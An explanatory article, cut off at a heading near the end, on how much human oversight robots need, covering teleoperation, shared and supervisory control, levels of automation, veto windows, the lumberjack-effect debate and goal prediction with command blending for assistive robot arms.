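# How much human oversight robots need: shared control, supervisory control and designs with minimal human control

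## What it means to control, share control with, or supervise a robot

Human oversight of a robot is everything a person does to watch, guide, approve, correct or stop it. Nearly every robot in use has some. A surgeon at a console directly moves the arms of an operating robot, while engineers on Earth send a Mars rover a goal and wait several minutes for the signal to arrive. Since the 1960s, engineers and human-factors researchers (who study how people and machines work together) have tried to find out how much oversight a given robot needs and what goes wrong when designers reduce it. Designers have reasons to reduce it, because operators cost money and get tired, and a slow radio link can make their help arrive too late. But robots keep meeting situations that nobody programmed them for, and a person has to notice when that happens.

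Suppose a smoke alarm goes off in an evacuated twenty-room office building, and a wheeled robot has to find the source. The robot has a camera, range sensors and a rough floor plan, and a radio links it to an operator in a van outside. The operator can run the robot in four ways.

### Four ways to run one robot

In teleoperation, the operator continuously steers the robot from a distance. For example, the robot moves while she pushes a joystick and stops when she lets go. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), in *Telerobotics*, call this direct control and place it at the end of a spectrum where the robot contributes no intelligence. Most remotely operated robots keep some direct control because that intelligence is difficult to build, so the operator has to supply it instead. People who work through video have poor depth perception and no peripheral vision, and Sheridan, in *Teleoperation,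 Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, warns that they easily lose track of where a remote arm is and which way it is moving. He was writing about manipulators, but someone using a camera to back a robot out of a cluttered office has the same problem.

In shared control, the person and the robot's software shape the same movement at the same time. The operator pushes the stick roughly towards a doorway, and the software bends the path so that the wheels clear the frame. She is still driving, and the robot moves only while she pushes the stick. Niemeyer and colleagues describe an example from surgery, in which a computer senses the beating of the heart and adds that motion to the surgeon's commands, so that the surgeon can work as if the heart were still. Another form of shared control is the "virtual fixture", a wall or guide rail that exists only in software and pushes back on the operator's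 hand. It guides the hand as a ruler does, but a programmer can change its stiffness or remove it.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors the robot and occasionally steps in, while the robot does the continuous steering and correcting. For example, an operator might mark ten rooms on a floor plan and tell the robot to look for heat. The robot then plans a route, drives it, avoids chairs and sends back a list of what it found. The name comes from an analogy with human staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back with a summary.

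Under full autonomy, a person starts the robot and collects the result but has no part in the work between. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, treat this as a special case of the relation between a person and a machine, in which the machine makes no use of that relation. In their test scenario, a small ground vehicle looks for fires that have just started around a factory. Its map covers only part of the area, and it may lose its radio link, satellite positioning or a sensor. They think the vehicle is unlikely to complete a whole mission alone, but they still require it to be able to continue without an operator because the link may fail. A robot designed to work under supervision may therefore need to be fully autonomous for a while if it loses contact with its operator.

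Real systems mix these modes. A person might supervise the search robot along the corridors and teleoperate it in one room full of fallen shelving. Researchers call this traded control, in which control passes back and forth and either the person or the machine is in charge at any one time.

Researchers define these terms differently. Sheridan uses "teleoperation" for all remote work and "telerobotics" for the supervised kind. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) counts any robot that a person controls from a distance as a telerobot, however much it does on its own. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, treats supervisory control as the general category, which includes manual, traded, shared and autonomous operation. Two papers on "supervisory control" may therefore describe quite different divisions of work between person and robot, so it helps to check who controlled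 what before comparing their results.

### Two control loops

A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring, comparing the measurement with a goal, and acting. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who introduced supervisory control with William Ferrell in 1967, described a supervised robot as two such loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the robot acts on the world. For example, its sensors find a door frame, its software corrects its heading, and its wheels turn. In the outer loop, a person reads the robot's reports and changes its instructions.

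*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes a system in which each loop has its own computer. A task-interactive computer, located with the motors and sensors, runs the job. A human-interactive computer, located with the operator, interprets commands, displays results and may offer advice. One human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive ones, which lets one person supervise several robots.

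The loops run at very different speeds. If the search robot drives at one metre per second and corrects its course ten times a second, it travels ten centimetres between corrections. If a person steers it over a link with a two-second round trip, it travels two metres before her response to a camera image can reach the wheels. The inner loop has to be fast, but the outer loop can be slow. The outer loop can also be open, meaning that the person sends no corrections and the robot works on the last instruction it received. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour as more intermittent than continuous, so a supervised robot's outer loop is normally open, and it may stay open for minutes or hours.

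Control loops distinguish the four modes more clearly than a count of features does. In teleoperation, the only loop runs through the person, so if the radio link breaks, nothing controls the wheels. In shared control, the person and the software both correct the same motion. In supervisory control, the inner loop is closed on board the robot, and the outer loop is opened and closed as needed. In full autonomy, the outer loop stays open for the whole job.

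Sheridan and Hennessy give a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. The strict definition requires the computer to close a loop through its own sensors. The broad one also covers a computer that translates a command into detailed actions and carries them out without checking the result. A robot of the strict kind, told to go to room 12, uses its sensors to guide itself there. A robot of the broad kind might convert "room 12" into a set number of turns of each wheel and execute them blind. The two look the same to an operator in the van until someone moves a desk into the robot's path. Sheridan and Hennessy note that supervisors in general see and act only through the computer, so they may not know which kind they have.

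Sheridan and Hennessy list five steps for the person in the outer loop: plan, instruct the computer, monitor, intervene where necessary, and learn from the result. (They also speak of inner and outer loops within this cycle, but there the terms refer to short and long delays in the supervisor's own feedback.) In the smoke alarm example, the operator decides to start with the east corridor, enters the rooms, watches the list of readings grow, takes over when the robot gets stuck behind a photocopier, and marks photocopiers on the plan next time. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, adds that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how well the person planned and instructed. A design that reduces oversight at one step can therefore increase it at another.

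### Where the research came from

Remote manipulation was first used to handle radioactive material. In the 1940s and 1950s, Raymond Goertz built arms at Argonne National Laboratory that let a person behind a shielded wall move a second pair of arms on the far side. Distance became a problem when people wanted to work on the seabed and in space, where signals arrive late. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, inserted a delay between the operator's controls and a remote manipulator. Without being told to, most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a short movement, stopped until the feedback caught up, and moved again. This strategy works, but it is slow. In a 1993 German experiment that controlled a robot aboard the Space Shuttle from the ground, the round trip took six to seven seconds. At six seconds a wait, a job of thirty separate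 moves would include three minutes of waiting. Supervisory control avoided these repeated waits because the operator needs to send a goal only once.

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how to divide the work of controlling undersea machines between a person and a computer. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank instead tried to make manual control workable by overlaying a prediction of the vehicle's movement on slow video or sonar images. He reported good control in simulations where steering was otherwise practically impossible. Later, military planners wanted to reduce staffing because a single unmanned aircraft could occupy a crew. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO study, Draper and van Breda set out the aim of having one person supervise several autonomous vehicles. However,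 one of the study's fifteen technology demonstrations still involved several crew members controlling a single unmanned aircraft.

### Minimal control

In a minimal-control design, the person gives few, brief or coarse commands and the robot fills in the rest. Minimal control is best understood as an aim that a designer can pursue in more than one mode, and it has no separate place on the spectrum of Niemeyer and colleagues. For example, control is minimal if a single nudge of the stick gets a robot through a door under shared control, or if one tap on the floor plan starts a search of the whole east wing under supervisory control. Mercier and colleagues come close to this idea in describing a physical machine's autonomy as its ability to minimise the need for supervision and act alone, though they note that autonomy has no universal definition.

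Giving a robot few commands does not always take little effort. An instruction such as "search the east wing" does not specify whether the robot should push at closed doors, so the operator must either know what the software will do or spend time finding out. McCandlish (1967) noted in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* that the supervisor of a machine that accepts complex instructions must organise her thoughts in the machine's terms. His operators needed more training for the supervisory mode than for direct control.

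### Four things that "how much oversight" can mean

A specification that calls for a robot with "little oversight" is ambiguous, because at least four quantities go by that name.

One measure of how much human oversight a robot needs is the share of a person's time it takes up, including time spent only watching. Another is the number of interventions, meaning episodes in which a person takes over, corrects or advises the robot. A designer may also count the decisions that need human consent, such as permission to force a door, where the robot may be able to proceed but lacks the authority. A fourth measure is the time within which a person must respond when the robot needs something.

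These can easily vary independently, as in two invented but ordinary examples: a patrol robot that drives round a warehouse at night among automatic forklifts, and the search robot in its evacuated building. When the patrol robot loses its position, it stops, possibly in a forklift lane, and someone has to move it within ten seconds. The search robot waits at each closed door for permission to open it, and a slow answer does no harm.

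| | Patrol robot, 8 hours | Search robot, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a person's time | 2 minutes of 480, or 0.4% | 30 minutes of 120, or 25% |
| Interventions | 2, of 1 minute each | 4, of 5 minutes each |
| Decisions that need consent | none | 20, of 30 seconds each |
| Time to respond | 10 seconds | no fixed limit |

The patrol robot is close to independent on the first three rows. The last row shows that somebody must stay within reach of its controls for all 480 minutes to do two minutes of work, which cancels most of the saving in staff time. The search robot's operator works much harder but can leave the desk between doors. Working time alone is therefore a poor guide to the staffing each robot needs. Measures such as neglect time (how long a robot can be ignored before its performance drops too far) and fan-out (how many similar robots one person can operate) build on the first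 two rows, and do not by themselves account for a deadline for the operator to respond.

Two of these quantities diverged in McCandlish's experiment. His operators used a simulated pair of fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and put it in a hole. They could steer the fingers directly or call up automatic routines for the three fiddly parts: grasping the block, searching for the hole, and setting the block down. He measured attention by the number of commands sent, reasoning that a supervisor who sends fewer signals has less to attend to. The routines eased the operators' perceptual burden more than they shortened the job. But operators also tended to want a picture while a routine was running, to stay confident that it was doing what they had intended. McCandlish called this evidence anecdotal, and the task was a two-dimensional toy problem. Still, it shows a weakness in the measure,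 because a command count leaves out the attention operators give to watching.

How much time people spend monitoring a robot depends partly on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy argue that an operator who does not trust the lower-level system may spend much more time checking it, and that this depends on the system's perceived rather than actual trustworthiness. Two operators who have identical robots and intervene equally often could therefore spend very different amounts of time on oversight. Oversight time measured in a crew's first week may not hold for the same crew a year later.

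Consent and response time also interact. At one level of the best-known scale of automation, the computer acts only with a person's approval, while at the next it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Moving the search robot up that one level would remove all twenty consents from the table and add a deadline to the bottom row.

Unlike the other quantities, the deadline sets a hard limit. If *D* is the time available after a failure, *d* the round-trip signal delay, and *r* the time a person needs to notice, understand and act, then the person can help only if *d* + *r* ≤ *D*. If ten seconds are available and the round trip takes six, as on the Shuttle experiment, the person has four seconds to respond. For a robot on Mars, the round trip alone takes longer than ten seconds, leaving no time for a person to respond. Sheridan reports that supervisory control proved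 useful even without signal delay, because a robot about to collide with something or drop what it is holding has to react faster than a distant operator can. When a person can't respond in time, the inner loop has to handle the failure. The patrol robot, for instance, could roll out of the forklift lane before it stops.

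## Choosing which decisions the human keeps

To reduce oversight, a designer first has to list the decisions the robot's job involves. For each one, the designer settles whether a person makes it, approves it, can stop it, or only hears about it afterwards. In the smoke alarm example, the operator still decided whether to open a closed door but no longer decided how to steer round a chair.

The best-known tool for choosing which decisions the human keeps is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens built it into a larger model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The table follows the version that Chen and colleagues adapted from the 2000 paper.

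| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
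| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Makes all decisions, acts, and ignores the person |

The steps on this scale change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the machine offers the operator fewer options. Between levels 5 and 6, it goes from waiting for the operator's approval to acting unless the operator objects. From level 7 upwards, the machine decides, and only its reporting varies. Moving up one level may therefore be trivial or may give the machine the final say, so an average level for a whole robot means very little.

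### Four stages, rated separately

The scale describes a single decision, but a robot also has to gather information before deciding and act afterwards. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. They also argue that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing them, so designers should ask what work each rating leaves for the operator.

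Suppose a drone with a thermal camera is looking for a missing hiker on a moor. When it finds a warm spot that might be a person, it can descend for a closer look, drop a radio, or carry on. Two designs could divide the work as follows.

| Stage | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The drone flies a search pattern and aims the camera | The same |
| Analysing it | Software scores each warm spot and shows only likely people | The operator watches the video and marks likely people |
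| Deciding | Level 4: the software suggests one response and the operator chooses | Level 7: the drone chooses a response to each mark, then reports it |
| Acting | The drone flies the manoeuvre | The same |

If the camera picks up 240 warm spots an hour, nearly all of them sheep, and the software in profile A shows the operator 12 of them, she spends four minutes an hour checking these at 20 seconds each. In profile B she makes no decisions about the drone's response, but she has to watch the video for the full 60 minutes. Profile B therefore takes up fifteen times as much of her time, even though it automates more of the deciding. Neither drone is clearly "more automated" overall, because A is more automated in analysis and B in deciding, and nobody has a common unit for the two.

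The profiles also fail differently. A hiker under a foil blanket may look cold to a thermal camera. In profile A, the software may then leave the hiker out of the 12. The operator is still nominally in charge of the decision, but the software has already made it without her knowing. In profile B, the operator might see the blanket on the video, or might miss it after watching sheep for three hours.

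An air traffic control experiment shows how errors at an early stage can affect a later one. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants in a simulation had a simple aid, which highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict, and a more advanced one. They were worse at noticing the advanced aid's failure when the highlighting had failed too, which suggests that they had relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. Having both aids could help as long as the simple one stayed reliable. For the drone, this means that an operator cannot independently check the software's suggestions if the same software chooses what she sees.

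A real system has many more tasks than this one. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, adapted the four-stage model for military planners who wanted one supervisor to replace crews of two or three. They interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems in successive groups, each working from what earlier groups had produced. Six experts first checked a list of roles and tasks. Thirteen from a drone manufacturer then said who did each task at the time, and whether a person or a machine should do it in future. A later stage identified what information the person and machine would have to exchange for some of the detection tasks. Cook and Smallman asked the experts what automation they expected but not which displays they preferred, because their earlier research had found people's intuitions about displays unreliable. The method produces a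 complete list of decisions to allocate, but the allocation is still expert opinion until someone tests it.

### Consent, exception and the veto window

Engineers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. The two may produce the same actions when the operator is attentive and has plenty of time. When she is busy, distracted or out of contact, a drone managed by consent hovers and waits, while one managed by exception goes ahead.

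The length of the veto window determines how much control the operator actually has. The signal delay *d* plus the time *r* she needs to judge a proposal must fit within the window *V*. If several proposals arrive together and she takes them in turn, she can review (*V* − *d*)/*r* of them, rounded down. With a 15-second window, a one-second delay and eight seconds for each review, she can review only one. If three drones ask to drop a radio at the same moment, two will drop theirs without review. She would need a 25-second window to review all three. If she vetoes none, a log of actions and vetoes would not show which drop she approved and which two she never reviewed.

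If the operator doesn't respond to a proposal, the machine waits under consent and acts under exception. A designer can choose between them by comparing the expected losses. Let *p* be the chance that the proposal is wrong, *W* the loss from a wrong action, and *L* the loss from delaying a right one. Exception is better when *p* × *W* is less than (1 − *p*) × *L*. Suppose one proposal in ten is wrong and delaying a right one wastes three minutes of searching. If an unnecessary descent wastes two minutes, exception loses an average of 0.2 minutes per unanswered proposal and consent loses 2.7. But if dropping the drone's only radio beside a sheep wastes an hour, exception loses an average of 6 minutes and consent still loses 2.7. The drone should therefore descend by exception and drop its radio by consent, rather than use one level for both.

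This calculation covers only an operator who doesn't respond, but one who does may still approve a mistake. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process was occasionally wrong. About half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. They also describe work by Mosier and colleagues, who found that airline pilots under time pressure decided faster and less accurately because they did not use all the available cues. Neither experiment varied the length of a veto window, but both suggest that the *r* in the formula should be the time needed for a proper check. A window based on the much shorter time needed to press a button would let the operator stop the drone but wouldn't give her time to find out whether she should.

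### The trade-off between routine work and failures

Besides taking up people's attention and time, automation may make them worse at taking over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while it works and worsen performance when it fails.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant a higher level within a stage, automation of a later stage, or both. Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the team ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and ranked its results by which differences were statistically significant. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed, then averaged it across experiments.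 Tau is +1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening) | 11 | −0.29 |

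The evidence is strongest for the routine benefit. The losses after a breakdown and in situation awareness were also statistically significant, though the loss in situation awareness only barely was. The fall in workload was not significant. These numbers measure how consistently the results agree on the direction of an effect, not how large it is. An experiment with two conditions and one significant difference scores +1 or −1 whether the difference is a second or a minute, so a designer cannot use the table to calculate how many extra seconds an operator will need after a failure.

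The team also analysed six experiments that compared automation of the first two stages with automation that helped choose the action. The trade-off was much steeper in these, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The team suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, and recommended keeping the operator involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over after a failure is a serious concern. In the drone example, this is a reason to be wary of giving profile A the level 7 decisions of profile B. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey helped write up both.

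The analysis also did not support the popular rule that a medium level of automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to help somewhat in routine work but add some risk after failures, so the right amount depends on how often the automation fails and how serious the consequences of a bad recovery are.

### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Most of the participants in those 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) looked separately at the four experiments that had used other people. Two tested military personnel, one tested air traffic controllers and one tested airline pilots. The pattern was much less clear in those four. More automation went with better routine performance for the pilots, worse routine performance in one of the military experiments, and no difference in the other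 two. None of the three experiments that measured situation awareness found an effect on it. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the trade-off might hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but nobody had shown it for complex work.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Neither workload nor the crews' performance in handling plant failures changed measurably.

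Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections. The most serious is that the experiment varied the computer system that guided crews through procedures, but the failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. This is like testing the search drone's detection software by breaking a propeller. The guidance system kept working, so it is no surprise if more of it did no harm.

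Their second objection was to how the experiment measured situation awareness. The crews had rated which plant readings were important, but an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two sides of the trade-off. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference after failures. Finally, the operators' own ratings did support the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given those ratings too little weight.

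In the ratings in Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), operators reported poorer cooperation with the automation and more difficulty with being out of the loop as the degree of automation rose. Both effects were statistically stronger than the improvement in situation awareness, which only just reached significance. In an earlier experiment in the same slides, automated procedures made participants more efficient at routine work and had no effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. But the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone rather than in crews, and did not have to use the automated system.

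Jamieson and Skraaning replied that null results still count as evidence, and said they suspected the effect was trivially small outside the laboratory. In 2024 they also questioned the narrow definition of failure behind the main objection. Automation can work as its designers intended and still cause problems, for example when a faulty sensor gives it false data. Laboratory experiments usually leave out such cases and instead switch the automation off or make it give a wrong answer.

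The objection about the valve seems right, so the nuclear experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. That does not show that the effect holds in professional work, though, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call its applicability to complex systems in real workplaces an open issue. Someone designing a drone for a rescue team should therefore treat the trade-off as a possible risk and test for it with trained rescuers. The tests should include cases where the detection software misses a person, reports one who isn't there, or receives bad data from the camera.

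### Are levels worth keeping?

Jamieson and Skraaning also object to describing automation by levels. In a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic plant scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check those classifications by measuring how many automatic controllers, protections and programs had been active, for how long, and how much the operators had done by hand. Different ways of combining these measures ranked the scenarios differently, and a scenario could receive almost any classification. None of the calculations reproduced the experts' judgements.

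Practitioners had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that had defined their cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy of levels. Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system separately or in combination, and these combinations don't fit a single order from low to high automation. Several airlines dropped their rigid definitions and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience had found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

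The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in its 2012 report on autonomy. It recommended that the department stop debating levels of autonomy and instead ask which functions to give to people and which to machines, in each phase of a mission and at each rank of command. A drone may fly itself during the search and need close guidance near a casualty, so a single level for the whole mission would not show when a person needs to guide it.

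Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw have a deeper objection to levels, which is that they divide control so that whatever the machine gains, the person loses. They start instead from interdependence, meaning the ways in which each party's work depends on the other's. They ask whether the person and the machine can observe each other's state, predict each other's actions and direct each other when needed. In profile A, a designer would therefore ask whether the operator can see the warm spots that the software rejected and tell it to look again for cold shapes. Adding these abilities would not change the drone's level on the scale, but both would help to find the hiker under the blanket.

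The defenders of levels accept some of this criticism. David Kaber, whose critical review of the concept prompted several of these replies, still thought it was handy and the best that human-factors researchers had to offer designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. The four-stage version already addresses part of the airlines' complaint because it allows several ratings instead of one. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a replacement doesn't make a poor predictor useful.

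Both sides have a point, because they are judging different uses. The stages are a good checklist because they lead a designer to ask who filters the information as well as who makes the decision, and the difference between levels 5 and 6 is real however they are numbered. But levels have a poor record of predicting workload or errors in new systems outside the laboratory, so a designer who needs those numbers will have to measure them. Some systems also change level during a mission, so the checklist may need a separate answer for each phase.

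### Decisions that a rule reserves for people

In oversight by authority, a rule leaves a decision with a person even if a machine would make it faster or more accurately. The rule depends on who should be accountable for the decision, which performance data alone cannot determine.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is the best-known example. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not fix a level or require a person to approve every shot. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, which roughly corresponds to control by consent. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select targets itself, but a person can step in and stop it, which roughly corresponds to control by exception.

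The directive generally requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or massed attacks, which leave a person the least time to use a veto. The rule can therefore guarantee that someone has the authority to stop the weapon, but whether that person can do so in time still depends on the veto window.

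Keeping a decision for a person can also have practical benefits. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots worked manually, with full automation, or with partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots made larger tracking errors when working manually than with either kind of automation, and they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. These results support leaving weapon release to the pilot on grounds of performance, at least in that task. However, the main reason for leaving it to the pilot is to get better judgement about what to attack, and faster monitoring is not evidence of that.

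### Work that the allocation leaves out

Even a careful allocation of decisions can underestimate how much people will have to do. Seapower's *Analyst* reported that Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, told an industry conference that the US Navy had expected some uncrewed surface vessels to run by themselves for months at a time. He said they lasted about a week before they needed repairs, maintenance and fuel, and that some might have to carry people all the time. Clark is an outside observer, and he named no vessels and gave no count of interventions, so the size of the problem is unclear from his account.

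If he is right, a six-month deployment would need about 26 service stops. A four-stage profile would omit them, because changing a filter is not a decision that anyone allocated to the vessel or its operator. Clark also pointed to the MQ-4C Triton, a surveillance aircraft that can fly its usual missions by itself but would need people to operate its sensors and tell it where to go if it were finding targets for missiles. He thought most military missions fall between full automation and remote control, and that planners find it hard to build a force around systems for these missions because they do not know how much human intervention a given mission will need.

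## Sharing control of one robot when the human gives little input

Consent and veto rules suit decisions that come up one at a time, such as whether a drone should drop a radio, but not a movement that a person and a robot's software shape together, because nobody can stop to approve each small correction. Suppose a woman with paralysis wants to pick up a bottle with a robot arm on her wheelchair. It takes six numbers to set the position and orientation of the arm's hand and a seventh to control the gripper, but her joystick has only two axes. *An assistive robot that enables people with amyotrophia to perform sequences* (2025), a paper on an arm that people control through electrical signals from their muscles, describes the usual workaround, mode switching. The user controls a few of the seven quantities at a time, for example forwards and sideways in one mode, then height and rotation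 in the next. With two axes she needs at least four modes, and she has to keep track of which one she is in.

Shared control can save much of this effort because the woman and the software have different information. The software can compute how to bring the hand to any object on the table, but a camera image doesn't show which one she wants. If the software can infer her goal from a few rough pushes on the stick, it can supply most of the movement. Researchers often call this version of shared control "shared autonomy".

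### Predicting the goal from rough input

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, split the robot's job into predicting what the user wants and deciding how strongly to act on the prediction. The simplest predictor picks the object closest to the robot's hand. They call it "amnesic" because it ignores how the hand got there. A better predictor uses the whole path so far, on the assumption that people head for their goals fairly efficiently. The bigger the detour the path would be on the way to an object, the less likely that object is the goal.

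In the simplest version of their formula, each possible goal *G* has an extra cost

*E*(*G*) = *C*(start to here) + *C*(here to *G*) − *C*(start to *G*)

The first term is the cost of the path the user took, and the other two are the costs of the best possible paths. The probability of *G* is proportional to P(*G*) × exp(−*E*(*G*)), where P(*G*) is how likely the goal was before the user moved.

Suppose that a mug and a bottle are equally likely goals and that each 10 cm of travel adds a penalty of one unit. The user moves the hand 30 cm straight ahead. The mug is now 30 cm to the right of the hand, and the bottle is 50 cm in front of it. The amnesic predictor picks the mug because it is closer. But the direct diagonal route from the starting point to the mug was 42.4 cm, and the route through the hand's present position is 60 cm. The extra penalty is therefore 1.76 units for the mug and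 zero for the bottle, which is straight ahead. The mug gets a weight of 0.17 (e^−1.76) and the bottle a weight of 1, so the bottle's probability is about 85%.

Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two predictors on movements they recorded from people steering a robot arm. The path-based predictor identified the right object for much more of each movement. The test put the amnesic predictor at a disadvantage because the target was always the farther of two objects. They estimated that a fair mix of targets would raise the amnesic predictor's success rate by almost 50 percentage points, but that the path-based predictor would still do better.

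Path-based prediction can also fail. If the bottle stands directly behind the mug, a straight path fits both equally well until the hand reaches the mug, and a slight wobble on the way shifts the prediction towards the bottle. A formula based on path length also doesn't allow for inefficient paths, and some of the users moved the arm one joint at a time to make the problem manageable.

### Blending two commands

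The most common way to use a prediction is to average the user's command with the software's:

*u* = (1 − *a*) *u*<sub>human</sub> + *a* *u*<sub>robot</sub>

Here *u*<sub>human</sub> is the motion the user commands, *u*<sub>robot</sub> is the motion the software would choose for the predicted goal, and *a* is the weight on the software. At *a* = 0 the user is teleoperating, and at *a* = 1 the software moves the arm alone. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older forms of assistance fit this formula. A virtual fixture, for example, blends the user's command with the nearest motion along the guide rail, and the rail's stiffness sets *a*.

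Blending lets a user do a precise task with imprecise input. Suppose the hand can drift sideways by at most 1 cm per second and still reach the bottle. Without help, that is also the limit on the user's sideways error. If the software's command is exactly right and its weight *a* is 0.5, her error counts for half, so she can be off by 2 cm per second. At *a* = 0.75, she can be off by 4 cm per second. But if the software predicts the wrong object, a larger *a* makes it harder for her to steer away from that object.

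For this reason, Dragan and Srinivasa argue that *a* should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. One measure they use is *c* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*), where *d* is the distance to the predicted goal and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If *D* is 1 metre and the hand is 50 cm from the bottle, *c* is 0.5. A designer still has to choose how *a* depends on *c*. A timid design might set *a* equal to *c* but cap it at 0.6, so the user always keeps some control, while an aggressive design might raise *a* to 1 as soon as *c* passes 0.4.

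Eight students tried both kinds of design, steering a robot arm by moving their own arms in front of a motion tracker. Each student used both designs on easy and hard reaches, with the robot's prediction either right or wrong. The experimenters made the prediction right by telling the robot the goal, and wrong by using the amnesic predictor, which at first predicted the nearer object when the student wanted the farther one.

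Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and they took 30 seconds longer when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right. The timid design was faster when the prediction was wrong. With correct predictions, the two designs were about equally fast on easy reaches, but every student was faster with the aggressive design on hard ones. Overall the aggressive design took 19 seconds longer, but this average is misleading because the experimenters had made the robot wrong in half the tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. This implies that aggressive help lost about five times as much time when the robot was wrong as it saved when the robot was right.

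The 16% comes from eight students and a table with two objects, so a designer shouldn't assume it holds for another robot. But the designer can easily repeat the calculation with the new robot's error rate and delays. In the journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), the same two researchers concluded that the weight should also depend on who the user is and how well they can do the task alone.

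### When the average is worse than either command

Averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. Suppose the wheeled robot from the smoke alarm example is approaching a pillar, and its centre has to pass at least 45 cm to one side of the pillar's centre. The operator steers to pass 60 cm to the left, while the software plans to pass 60 cm to the right. With *a* = 0.5, the robot drives straight into the pillar. With *a* = 0.3, it aims 24 cm left of centre and still hits. Every weight between 0.125 and 0.875 causes a collision, so the blend is safe only if nearly all the weight goes to either the operator or the software.

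This happens because the safe paths form two separate groups, one on each side of the pillar. The same problem arises when an arm can grasp a mug from either side but not from the middle. Setting *a* according to confidence doesn't solve it, because moderate confidence produces the intermediate weights that send the robot into the pillar.

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending can't trap the robot in a place that no user input will get it out of, except in contrived cases, such as software that exactly cancels whatever the user does. This guarantee only covers getting stuck, so the robot can still collide with an obstacle. A designer can reduce that risk by having the software pass the obstacle on whichever side the operator is already steering towards, but the software has to detect the operator's choice in time. Another solution is to choose one complete action instead of averaging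 commands.

### Helping before the goal is clear

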